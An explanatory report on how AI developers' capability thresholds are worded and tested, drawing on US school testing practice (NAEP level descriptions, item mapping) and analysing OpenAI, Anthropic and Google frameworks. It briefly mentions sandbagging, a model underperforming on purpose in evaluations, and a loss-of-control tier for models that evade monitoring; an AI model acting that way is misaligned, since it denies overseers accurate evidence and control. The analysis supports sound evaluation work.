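# Do the tasks match the words? Level descriptions and task alignment for AI capability thresholds

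## Capability thresholds, level descriptions and the tasks that test them

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, defined in words, that triggers safeguards or other duties when a model reaches it. Developers of the most advanced AI models publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Most of the thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyber attacks or the automation of AI research. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, compares the results with the threshold's description, and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The reliability of that decision depends on how well the tests match the description. School examiners have struggled with the same problem for decades, since they also have to judge whether a student fits a description such as "proficient in mathematics" from a limited number of questions.

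### Who uses thresholds, and what they trigger

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible while the science is young.

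OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when it could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and safeguards must then also cover its development. Internal safety leaders review the evidence and make recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way, though OpenAI was still applying the Critical level that September. Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development.

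Thresholds now have a place in law too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory must therefore always claim to the regulator that its model is below some tier. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate governance framework how its practices fit both sets of rules.

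Loose wording is now a financial risk for developers in California, who can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains unclear. They also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

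OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes extending thresholds to the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each one, and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) would serve alongside other evaluations as a common metric. But a perplexity value doesn't describe what a model at that value can do, so someone would still have to write that description.

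### From the words to a verdict

Five links connect a threshold's wording to the claim that a model is above or below it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers most of them.

1. The words. A threshold contains a level description: a statement of what a system at that level can do.
2. The threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what now prevents them. Google's analysts trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need.
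3. The task suite, the set of tests whose results decide the matter. Google aims its "early warning evaluations" at the specific scenarios in the threat model.
4. The scores. The developer marks the model's work and compares the result with a cut score, the lowest score that puts a test-taker or model in the level. Google's nearest equivalent is an "alert threshold", which may mix test results with expert judgment and should go off before the model arrives at the level itself.
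5. The claim. Developers publish it in a system card, the document that reports a model's test results and the safety decisions that followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains two such claims: the company judged the model to be above its first chemical and biological threshold and below its second, "with some uncertainty".

A fault in any link invalidates the claim, and the later links don't reveal it. Scores look just as precise when the tasks test the wrong thing. An outsider also can't always inspect the third link by reading the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, notes that OpenAI's document has thresholds and responses but no details of the capability tests.

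Some threshold decisions don't rely on a task suite. For its thresholds on automating AI research, Google may also use information about how much AI is speeding up its own work. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it declared its threshold on the pace of AI progress met based on what it expected from future models, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had placed its newest model below that threshold in a system card dated the day before the filing.

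### A shop and a quiz

Suppose a developer sets the threshold "can run a small online shop unaided" and tests it with forty multiple-choice questions, ten each on pricing, stock, customer messages and sales tax. The cut score is thirty.

A model could pass a forty-question shopkeeping quiz with thirty correct answers while getting every tax question wrong, and a shop it ran would soon have tax problems. Even a model that scores forty out of forty might be unable to run a shop, because the quiz doesn't test whether it can notice a late parcel on Tuesday and remember on Thursday that the customer is owed a refund. Suppose a month of shopkeeping consists of thirty daily rounds, and the model gets each round right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't fix them, its chance of finishing the month without an error is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

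Specialists in testing call this fault construct underrepresentation, which means that a test fails to sample an important part of the ability (the "construct") it is meant to measure. The quiz misses some topics and also some demand levels. A task's demand level is the complexity of the thinking or action it requires. Picking the right refund rule from four options demands much less than settling a dispute with a customer who is partly in the right, though both belong under "customer messages".

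Now suppose a model scores twelve on the quiz but runs a real shop well. It scores low because the quiz forbids looking up tax rates, which the model does when it needs them, and because it answers in full sentences when the marking program accepts only a single letter. This is called construct-irrelevant difficulty, which means that a task is hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Children face it when a mathematics problem is written in prose they can't yet read.

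The description is also too vague. "Unaided" might or might not allow a person to open the bank account, and "run" could mean for a week, or for a year at a profit. Somebody has to rewrite the sentence, because more questions won't settle what these words mean.

### Content alignment, and the other alignment

Content alignment is the match between what a description claims and what the tasks test. It is unrelated to the better-known use of "alignment" in AI, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. A suite can have good or bad content alignment whatever the goals of the model being tested. The shared word can be confusing because developers use the AI sense in the same frameworks. Google, for instance, groups some capability levels under the heading of misalignment.

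The educational term "alignment" grew out of school reform. Norman Webb, an American researcher, defined it in 1997 as the degree to which expectations and assessments agree and together guide a school system toward students learning what they should. *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems* (Forte, 2017), a paper for American state education officials, shifts the emphasis to how people interpret and use a score, and holds that a test has no alignment in itself. The same shop quiz might be a fair basis for "knows the basic rules of retail" and a useless one for "can run a shop".

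That ties content alignment to validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score in a particular way. Reynolds and Moncaleano (2021), in *Digital Module 26*, a training course for people who carry out alignment studies, begin from the same connection. The American professional standards for testing, as Forte sets them out, name five places to look for evidence:

- content, meaning how well the tasks reflect the intended domain;
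- cognitive processes, or whether test-takers think in the way the task intends (a model that repeats a memorised answer does not);
- internal structure, or whether scores on different parts relate to one another as expected;
- external relationships, for example whether high scorers on the quiz also do well with real shops;
- consequences, or whether the decisions that follow are the ones people intended.

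Forte thinks alignment depends most on the first and the last, though she wants evidence from all five. A developer who publishes only a score and a cut score has supplied very little of that evidence.

### Why "below" and "above" need different evidence

A single fault in the testing can wreck one conclusion and leave the opposite one standing.

| Fault in the testing | Low score, so "below"? | High score, so "above"? |
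|---|---|---|
| The suite leaves out part of the description | Weaker | Weaker |
| The model had poor tools or little computing time | Weaker | Unharmed |
| Something irrelevant made the tasks hard | Weaker | Unharmed |
| The tasks demand more than the description | Weaker | Unharmed |
| The tasks demand less than the description | Unharmed | Weaker |
| The model had seen the answers | Unharmed | Weaker |

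Gaps in test coverage weaken a claim that a model is below a threshold, because a model can often reach the threshold by more than one route, and testing one route can't rule out the others. If every route passes through the same step, however, failure at that step is enough to show that the model is below the threshold, and evaluators don't need to test the rest. Google's definition, a minimal set of capabilities that a model must possess, lends itself to this argument. The argument holds only if the threat model is right that the step can't be avoided. Where the threshold concerns help to people, it also assumes that the person can't supply the missing step.

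A claim that a model is below a threshold also depends on testing the model's best performance. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. It includes scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts) and generous inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer). Google tries to provide both, but acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk. In METR's comparison, seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment on elicitation. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it is still working out how to evaluate.

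Tasks need to match the level descriptions because the case for a model's safety can depend on the test results. Stelling and colleagues describe "inability arguments" as one of the usual ways to argue for a model's safety. These arguments hold that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. Google applies the same reasoning when it deems a model's risk acceptable because the model reaches none of Google's levels.

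Showing that a model is above a threshold doesn't require full elicitation. If a model runs the shop for a year with clumsy tools and a small budget, it can run the shop. The risk here is that the test was easier than the real task, because the answers were in the training data, a tester stepped in at an awkward moment, or the shop had no real customers. So a suite of simplified tasks can give good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but only as long as the model fails them. Passing them removes that evidence without showing that the model is above the threshold.

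OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after further evaluations, then placed the model at Critical, making it the first to get that designation. For the twenty-five days in between, OpenAI did not have grounds to say whether Astra was above or below the threshold. A cautious developer will treat a model in that position as above it, because wrongly placing a model below the threshold leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, while wrongly placing it above mostly wastes money and sacrifices useful features.

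### Why two of the cases come from schools

American schools worked on the matching problem because a 1994 federal law required states to write content and performance standards and give tests aligned with them. Federal reviews of the states' systems began in 1999. Early on, according to Forte, Webb found that some states wrote detailed indicators and others only broad strands of a subject, so anyone comparing standards with a test first had to deal with the difference in detail. The same difficulty is worse when comparing a one-sentence AI threshold with a large suite of specific tasks.

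Two parts of that work apply to AI. The American school achievement levels show why different users need different kinds of level description, and Webb's method gives trained raters a procedure for checking a test against its standards. The AI cases cover autonomous replication, cyber attack, biological assistance, automated AI research and the capability scales of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The analogy with schools is limited because examiners can check the wording of a school standard against actual pupils, many of whom have already learned what it describes. AI thresholds often describe harms that nobody has observed and that no tester could safely stage, so developers have to rely on stand-ins.

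## The American school achievement levels and four kinds of level description

Written level descriptions were very rare in American school testing before the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) adopted them in 1990. NAEP is a federal programme that has tested samples of pupils since 1969. It now covers grades 4, 8 and 12 and publishes results for the country, the states and some large cities, but never for individual children. Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board in 1988 to set NAEP's policy, and the Board chose three levels (Basic, Proficient and Advanced), each with a description and a cut score. In grade 4 mathematics, Basic starts at 214 points, Proficient at 249 and Advanced at 282. According to Davidson's *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, which the Board commissioned, most states now use such descriptions too.

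### Who writes NAEP's descriptions, and when

The Board starts with a policy definition of each level, which applies to every subject and grade. Proficient means "solid academic performance", and Basic means partial mastery of the knowledge that Proficient work requires. The committee that plans a subject's test then drafts preliminary descriptions, mostly for the people who write the test questions, or items. Next, five to ten subject experts condense the drafts. After the public comments on them, the Board adopts a final version. A panel recommends cut scores only after this, usually by judging how pupils on the borderline of a level would do on each item.

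The Board has followed this order only since 1998, according to *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018), a review for the research organisation HumRRO. Earlier descriptions were written before, during or after the setting of cut scores. *Validity of the Achievement Levels* (2017), a chapter of the National Academies' independent evaluation, reports that in 1992 the panels that set the first cut scores also drafted the descriptions, at the end of the same five-day meeting. In 1996 the Board adopted cut scores very different from those its panel had recommended, and the descriptions had to change to fit.

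Even the Board's policy left the purpose of the descriptions unclear. Papers from the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards Design and Methodology* (2018) listed several points to reconsider, including how far the preliminary descriptions should guide item writers and whether a description covered a whole level or only its lower boundary.

### Four descriptions with four uses

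Egan, Schneider and Ferrara published a framework in 2012 that separates four kinds of description by purpose. Michaels and colleagues, including Egan, describe it roughly as follows.

| Kind | What it describes | Main readers | When people write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The general intent of the level | Policymakers | First |
| Range | Knowledge and skills across the whole level | Item writers, teachers | Before the items, with a revision after the cut scores |
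| Target | Performance right at the cut score | Panels that set cut scores | Before the cut scores |
| Reporting | What pupils in the level have shown they can do | Parents, reporters, the public | After the cut scores |

Each description develops the one before it. The range description spells out the policy description for every strand of the subject, in as much detail as the item writers need. The target description draws on the range description but focuses on the skills that best separate pupils just above the cut score from pupils just below it. (Some authors call it a "threshold" description, a term unrelated to capability thresholds.) The panel uses the target description to set the cut score. Experts then revise the range description to fit the final cut score, and write the reporting description from pupils' results. The wording in AI developers' frameworks can be sorted into the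 same four kinds.

Grade 4 subtraction shows how much the four kinds of description can differ. NAEP's policy definition of Basic, "partial mastery", doesn't mention subtraction. In the mathematics framework's description, which serves as the range description, Basic pupils are expected to "perform simple computations with whole numbers". An item writer would need more detail, such as that the level runs from 58 − 23 up to 402 − 178, where the pupil has to borrow across a zero. A target description might then read: "A pupil with exactly 214 points subtracts two-digit numbers correctly when no borrowing is needed, and sometimes when it is." (The subtraction range and the target description are invented for illustration.) According to NAEP's reporting description, which was written from actual results, Basic pupils "can likely" add and subtract multi-digit whole numbers, including with regrouping,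 the American term for borrowing and carrying.

A panel that worked from the range description instead of the target one might expect every Basic pupil to solve 402 − 178 and so set the cut score too high. To avoid treating early drafts as final, Smarter Balanced, a group that produces tests for several states, labelled its policy, range and target descriptions "initial" until it had results from a national field test and had set its cut scores. It planned to add the reporting descriptions afterwards.

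### What pupils should do and what they can do

Before the 2012 framework, specialists argued about whether to write descriptions before or after setting the cut scores. Perie (2007), in *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors*, a draft of a paper published the following year, wanted them written early enough to guide the item writers. She argued that if people write them afterwards, the cut scores and whichever items are on the test determine a policy that policymakers should have decided first. She also cited an experiment by Impara, Giraud and Plake, in which panelists without a clear definition of the borderline pupil recommended a wider spread of cut scores.

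In 1997, Lewis and Green had argued instead for general policy definitions at the start and detailed descriptions only after the cut scores were set, so that the details would reflect what pupils had demonstrated on the test.

Mercado and Egan found in 2005 that descriptions written before the cut scores did not match descriptions derived from them, so the choice of route affects the text. They proposed a compromise in which the panel works from a statement of what pupils should do, and experts then adjust the statement to reflect what pupils at each level can do.

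Perie seems right about how to set a standard, because someone has to decide how good is good enough before seeing the results. An AI developer who defined a dangerous level after testing a model could define it so that the model fell below it. Lewis and Green seem right about what to tell the public, because a parent who reads that a third of pupils are Proficient wants to know what those pupils did. The compromise is risky if the adjusted text replaces the original, because readers may then mistake a lowered expectation for a finding. Keeping both texts avoids this, and Michaels and colleagues recommend comparing them and treating a difference as a problem for the validity of the levels.

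Michaels and colleagues examined NAEP in 2018 and found that it was publishing expectations where readers would look for results. Visitors to the results website who clicked on the question mark beside "Proficient" read that fourth-graders at that level "should consistently apply" their knowledge to solving problems. The sentence appeared next to real percentages, but it described the Board's expectations, not how students had performed. The reviewers thought "can" statements would be more useful to most readers but left the choice to the Board. Readers can misread an announcement that an AI model has reached a capability threshold in the same way, because the threshold's wording describes what the developer was looking for, which may be more than the model did in the tests.

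### Item mapping

To write a reporting description, experts need to know which items the pupils at a level usually answer correctly. They find out by item mapping. The National Academies describe how a 2009 study of grade 12 mathematics did it:

1. For each item, statisticians estimated the probability of a correct answer for pupils in each level and averaged it within the level.
2. They assigned the item to the level at which the average reached 0.67.
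3. They subtracted the average for the next level down, and dropped the item if the difference was among the smallest 40% of all such differences. An item that both levels answer about equally well says little about what separates them.
4. Six mathematics experts described the skills that each remaining item required, and then summarised the skills for each level.
5. The experts rated how well their summaries matched the existing descriptions.

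Suppose that 402 − 178 is an item on a grade 4 test, and that 38% of pupils below Basic answer it correctly, along with 70% at Basic, 92% at Proficient and 98% at Advanced. The item maps to Basic, the lowest level at which at least 67% of pupils answer correctly. The gap to the level below is 32 percentage points, which is enough if the minimum gap is, say, 20 points. The summary for Basic therefore includes subtraction with borrowing.

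A different rule would have given a different description. The item maps on NAEP's website use a criterion of 0.74 for multiple-choice items, which would move this item up to Proficient and its skill into the Proficient description. Perie (2018) mentions another rule in *Validating Achievement Level Descriptors*, a paper for the Board. Under that rule, no more than 33% of pupils in the level below may answer correctly, so this item would map to no level, because 38% of the pupils below Basic can do it.

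"Can" in these descriptions therefore means something like "gets it right two times out of three". That's good enough for a school report, but a much lower success rate could matter for a dangerous AI capability, because a user can often try again. A model that succeeds on one attempt in three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − (2/3)^5). A reporting description for an AI model would have to give both the success rate and the number of attempts.

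Item mapping also does not settle which pupil the description should fit. Michaels and colleagues point out that a list of all the skills in the Proficient range fits a pupil near the top of the range, and that a pupil who has just reached the cut score will lack many of them. The statistics do not reveal construct-irrelevant difficulty either, such as a wrong option that looks nearly right, so the experts also have to read the items. Perie describes a review of an environmental science exam in which five experts agreed with the statistical placement of most items. They unanimously agreed on where the rest belonged instead, and the exam's descriptions changed as a result.

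The method would need adapting for AI because it relies on many pupils at each level, whereas a developer with a new model has only one test-taker. The developer could run that model many times to estimate how reliable it is, or pool the results of many models to estimate how common a skill is among them, but these are different probabilities.

### How well NAEP's expectations matched its results

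According to the National Academies, a review panel of eighteen experts met in 1992 to improve the wording of the first mathematics descriptions, and panelists called the descriptions "not useful" and "indefensible". Ten of the eighteen had helped to set the original cut scores. Three panelists thought that none of the published items represented the Advanced level in grade 12. They searched the entire pool of items and concluded that it contained none of the kind they were looking for. Changing the cut score could not have fixed that, and rewording the description could have fixed it only by removing the claim.

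Silver and Kenney then asked fourteen mathematics educators who had not taken part in the earlier work to sort the items into levels using the revised descriptions, and calculated the cut scores this sorting implied. In all but one comparison, the official cut score fell outside the range they obtained. They warned against retrofitting levels to a test not designed to report them. This applies equally to an AI developer who adopts an existing benchmark to test a new threshold.

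The Board lowered the cut scores slightly and revised the descriptions again. ACT, the testing company that ran the process, had eleven reviewers sort the items once more. They agreed on the level of only about 60% of the items, and pupils at each level answered about 65% of the items assigned to that level correctly. ACT considered the descriptions reasonably clear, but six of the eleven reviewers had worked on the original descriptions. Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995), in *Mapping test items to the 1992 NAEP mathematics achievement level descriptions*, were more critical and concluded that it was not appropriate to infer that pupils at a level could do what its description said they should. They recommended starting again, with levels and items developed together.

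In 1994, Congress ordered that the achievement levels keep "trial" status until an evaluation found them reasonable, reliable, valid and informative to the public.

The 2009 studies gave mixed results. In grade 12 mathematics, 171 of 225 items mapped to one of the three levels, and the experts rated the match with the existing descriptions as moderate to strong. Another 38 items were too hard to map even to Advanced, so the summaries left out the skills they tested. In grade 4 reading, 38 of 139 items mapped to no level. Five experts compared their grade 4 summaries with the descriptions that had guided the item writers. Four rated the match weak at Advanced, and three rated it weak at Proficient.

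In their evaluation, the National Academies called agreement among the test framework, items, descriptions and cut scores "fundamental to the validity of inferences about student achievement". They asked for new studies of mathematics in grades 4 and 8, where the descriptions dated from 1993, and further work on grade 4 reading and grade 12 mathematics.

The Board changed its policy in 2018 to require descriptions based on pupils' performance, and in 2020 it hired the testing company Pearson to produce them. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Achievement Level Descriptor Review Study* (2022) describes the design. Pearson used the 2019 reading and mathematics tests for all three grades. After a pilot in October 2021, new panels of teachers and other educators met online for five days in February 2022. They reviewed the items, summarised what pupils at each level had shown they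 could do, and compared the summaries with the framework's descriptions. The Board planned to use the resulting "can likely" statements in its 2022 report on grades 4 and 8.

Davidson reports that most of the panelists' judgments rated the match as moderate or strong, with an exception at the Advanced level in grade 12 mathematics. This is better than the 1992 results, but vague expectations are easy to match. For example, almost any correct answer in whole-number arithmetic is consistent with "simple computations with whole numbers". The panelists had also written the summaries themselves.

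Members of the Board's committee held that the ratings had no bearing on whether to adopt the new descriptions, because the descriptions came from real results and were accurate regardless of the expectations in the older text. That is a fair defence of the reporting descriptions, but it doesn't help a reader who takes "Advanced" in grade 12 to mean a pupil has met the framework's expectations for that level.

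The National Academies had indicated that this work might be enough to end the levels' trial status, depending on the results. The Commissioner of the National Center for Education Statistics, who makes that decision, wanted more evidence of validity. The levels were still officially on trial when Davidson compiled the evidence, about three decades after Congress imposed that status.

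## What the AI developers' frameworks describe and what they leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a lot about what makes a capability level dangerous but very little about what a model that only just reaches that level can do. Most of their wording is policy description. The other three kinds of description appear in fragments, often in footnotes or documents for regulators.

The frameworks change often, so the edition matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. But when it placed Astra at Critical for cyber attack in September 2026, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 edition. Two weeks earlier, according to Constantin, the company had said the framework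 no longer fitted the systems it was building. In November it was still using the labels "High" and "Critical" for new models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its ninth edition in under three years. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, is the fourth edition listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

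### Sorting the wording into four kinds

OpenAI's general definitions of High and Critical serve the same purpose as NAEP's "solid academic performance". They apply to every kind of risk, and their only figures concern the size of the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that could appear earlier. Anthropic no longer uses its general ladder of "AI Safety Levels" for future models and keeps those labels only for protections already in place.

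Below its general definitions, OpenAI describes each level of each risk in a sentence or two. The High biological level, for example, concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. These descriptions are hard to classify. Like target descriptions, they mark a lower boundary, because a model far beyond the boundary also satisfies them. But they are nearly as general as policy descriptions, and they leave out what a model just short of the level would fail to do.

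The thresholds that include numbers come closest to target descriptions. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth, which implies a baseline of about twenty weeks. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

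| Kind | Nearest text in the frameworks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | General definitions of High, Critical and Google's two types of level | Little, for this purpose |
| Range | Examples in the tiers that OpenAI wrote for regulators | Detail on each skill, from the bottom of the level to the top |
| Target | Figures for speed and cost in the thresholds on automated research | What a model just below the boundary can't do |
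| Reporting | Test results and verdicts in system cards and Anthropic's Risk Reports | A duty to state what the model can do, and how reliably |

OpenAI sets cut scores without the target descriptions that school panels use to set theirs. Before each release, it runs automated tests and compares the results with "indicative thresholds", performance levels it chose in advance. Its framework doesn't give the values of these thresholds or a method for choosing them. OpenAI may follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts, and its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

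Google can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could be the right decision, since the early tests may have been too easy. But Perie's objection to defining school standards after the results are in also applies here, and without a target description, nobody outside Google can tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

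### What system cards report

System cards are the natural place for reporting descriptions, but the developers' own rules don't require any. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may redact or summarise these. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model and a more thorough Risk Report every three to six months, which must set out the evidence about each model's capabilities and discuss whether the company thinks the model has crossed a threshold. A developer could follow all of these rules by publishing a list of scores and a verdict, with nothing like NAEP's "can likely" statements. Readers would then have to work out for themselves what a model with that verdict can do.

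When a developer puts the verdict into words, it may only repeat the threshold. OpenAI explained the Critical rating by writing that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This is nearly a paraphrase of the framework's threshold. It may well be true, but readers can't tell which parts OpenAI observed. NAEP's website had the same fault when it printed expectations beside real percentages.

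OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber in November came closer to a reporting description because it described something the model had helped people do. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. A full reporting description would also include how many attempts this took and how much of the work the researchers did.

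### The tiers written for regulators

The European Union's Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, so a developer must write something it can test. The developer does not have to describe the whole span of a tier, and one sentence and a cut score for each tier would arguably be enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 with the Code and California's law in mind, goes a little further. It has three tiers for each of three risks: cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Each tier has a description and examples. For weapons, the descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI offers no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

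The examples are the closest thing to a range description in any of these documents. Tier 1 also fills a gap that OpenAI left in 2025, when it dropped its "Low" and "Medium" levels because it didn't use them in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online commentary, objected that the lower levels had helped people place models on a scale and compare them.

A test writer would still struggle to use the examples. In the weapons tiers, a Tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a Tier 2 model "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A test writer with a question about a failed laboratory procedure couldn't tell which tier it belongs to. In the cyber tiers, the description places a model in Tier 2 if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.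 But the examples join several abilities with "and", including stealthy long-running campaigns. A model could therefore meet the description by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, yet match few of the examples.

OpenAI's tiers cover self-improvement under loss of control instead of separately. A Tier 2 model in that category is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks and can also evade monitoring. The Preparedness Framework's definition of High for self-improvement does not refer to experts or evasion, so a model could reach High under that framework while remaining in Tier 1 for loss of control.

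### How the frameworks scored on thresholds

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against risk management in older industries. One of their four dimensions, risk analysis and evaluation, covers thresholds and "key risk indicators", which are measurable signs of how much risk a model poses. By their standard, a developer with a good framework pairs each indicator with a required strength of safeguards, leaves a safety margin, and pauses if it can't meet the requirement.

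One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Each score runs from 0%, for a topic that a company never mentions, to 100%. Phrases such as "may consider" score lower than firm commitments. OpenAI scored highest on risk analysis and evaluation with 28%, and Meta got 27%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got 21%, and the median was 17%. Overall, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%.

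A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such score of the four dimensions. No company has written very good thresholds, so improving them will take more than catching up with the leader.

Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, partly because it publishes concrete scenarios. One describes the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with fully patched software and multi-factor login. A test writer could start work from that description, but would first have to define OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets".

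These scores measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model. They also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten. Their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework, which ranked third. The researchers graded only the frameworks, not system cards, so none of their 65 criteria could replace a comparison of the tasks with the wording.

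Companies might avoid precise thresholds because they would have to explain any results that exceeded them, and the study includes a possible example. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, released in August, left those thresholds out. The order of events doesn't prove a motive.

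### One threshold worked through

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The level is an early milestone, meant to leave time for safety work before a model reaches Critical.

The range, target and reporting descriptions below, and all their figures, are invented for illustration. The range description has to specify which tasks count. A research engineer writes the code for experiments, runs them and finds out why any failed, but may or may not choose which experiments to run. The description also has to extend up to Critical, where OpenAI refers to a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

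| Skill | Near the bottom of High | Near the top of High |
|---|---|---|
| Building experiments | Writes and runs a one-day experiment from a written plan | Designs and runs a month-long study from a one-line question |
| Finding faults | Explains a failed training run when the logs contain the cause | Finds faults that nobody had noticed, across several teams' code |
| Reading results | Produces correct charts and flags odd values | Judges whether the results support the claim and picks the next experiment |
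| Working with people | Asks when a plan is unclear | Works for weeks with a short weekly review |

A single label covers the wide range between the two columns, so a reader who learns that a model is rated High can't tell whether it saves researchers some coding or runs most of their projects.

The hard questions about the target description are how reliably the model must work and how much supervision it may need. Suppose a human engineer takes on five one-day tasks a week, each of which would have taken the researcher eight hours. The engineer gets 90% right, and the researcher spends an hour per task explaining and checking. The engineer then saves the researcher 5 × (0.9 × 8 − 1) = 31 hours a week.

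If a model gets 60% of tasks right and each task takes two hours to check, it saves 0.6 × 8 − 2 = 2.8 hours per task. With eleven tasks a week, it saves about as much time as the engineer, but the researcher spends 22 hours a week checking work instead of five. Whether that is an equivalent "impact" depends on whether OpenAI cares about hours saved or about how the researcher spends the week. If the success rate were below 25%, checking would take more time than the model saved.

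A target description might then read:

> At the boundary, a model takes on seven one-day engineering tasks a week for each researcher. Researchers accept 70% of the results without rewriting them and spend no more than an hour on each task. The model fails most tasks that would take an engineer a week. A model just below the boundary does equally well on two-hour tasks, but researchers have to rewrite most of its work on one-day tasks.

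With these figures, the model saves 7 × (0.7 × 8 − 1), or about 32 hours a week, slightly more than the engineer. OpenAI's sentence could still reasonably be read as excluding this model, because a good mid-career engineer handles projects lasting months and the model fails at week-long tasks. But the word "impact" suggests that a model could also qualify by completing many shorter tasks. A test suite of one-day tasks would suit only this second reading.

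The word "every" is also a problem. If a model gives 60% of researchers the help of two engineers and the other 40% no help, the average is 1.2 engineers per researcher, which is above the threshold, but the model has not helped every researcher.

The 2024 baseline is the hardest part to test. Researchers who joined OpenAI later have no 2024 baseline, and those who were there can't easily go back to working as they did then. A set of tasks that researchers completed and timed in 2024 would help, if OpenAI kept one. OpenAI would also have to decide whether "impact" means the productivity of researchers or the pace of AI progress. Anthropic points out that these differ, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

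A reporting description comes last, once there are results:

> Researchers on ten teams gave the model 400 one-day tasks. They accepted 71% of its first attempts and spent a median of 55 minutes on each task. Models at this level can likely build and run an experiment from a written plan. This model completed 18% of week-long tasks, and nobody tested whether it can choose experiments.

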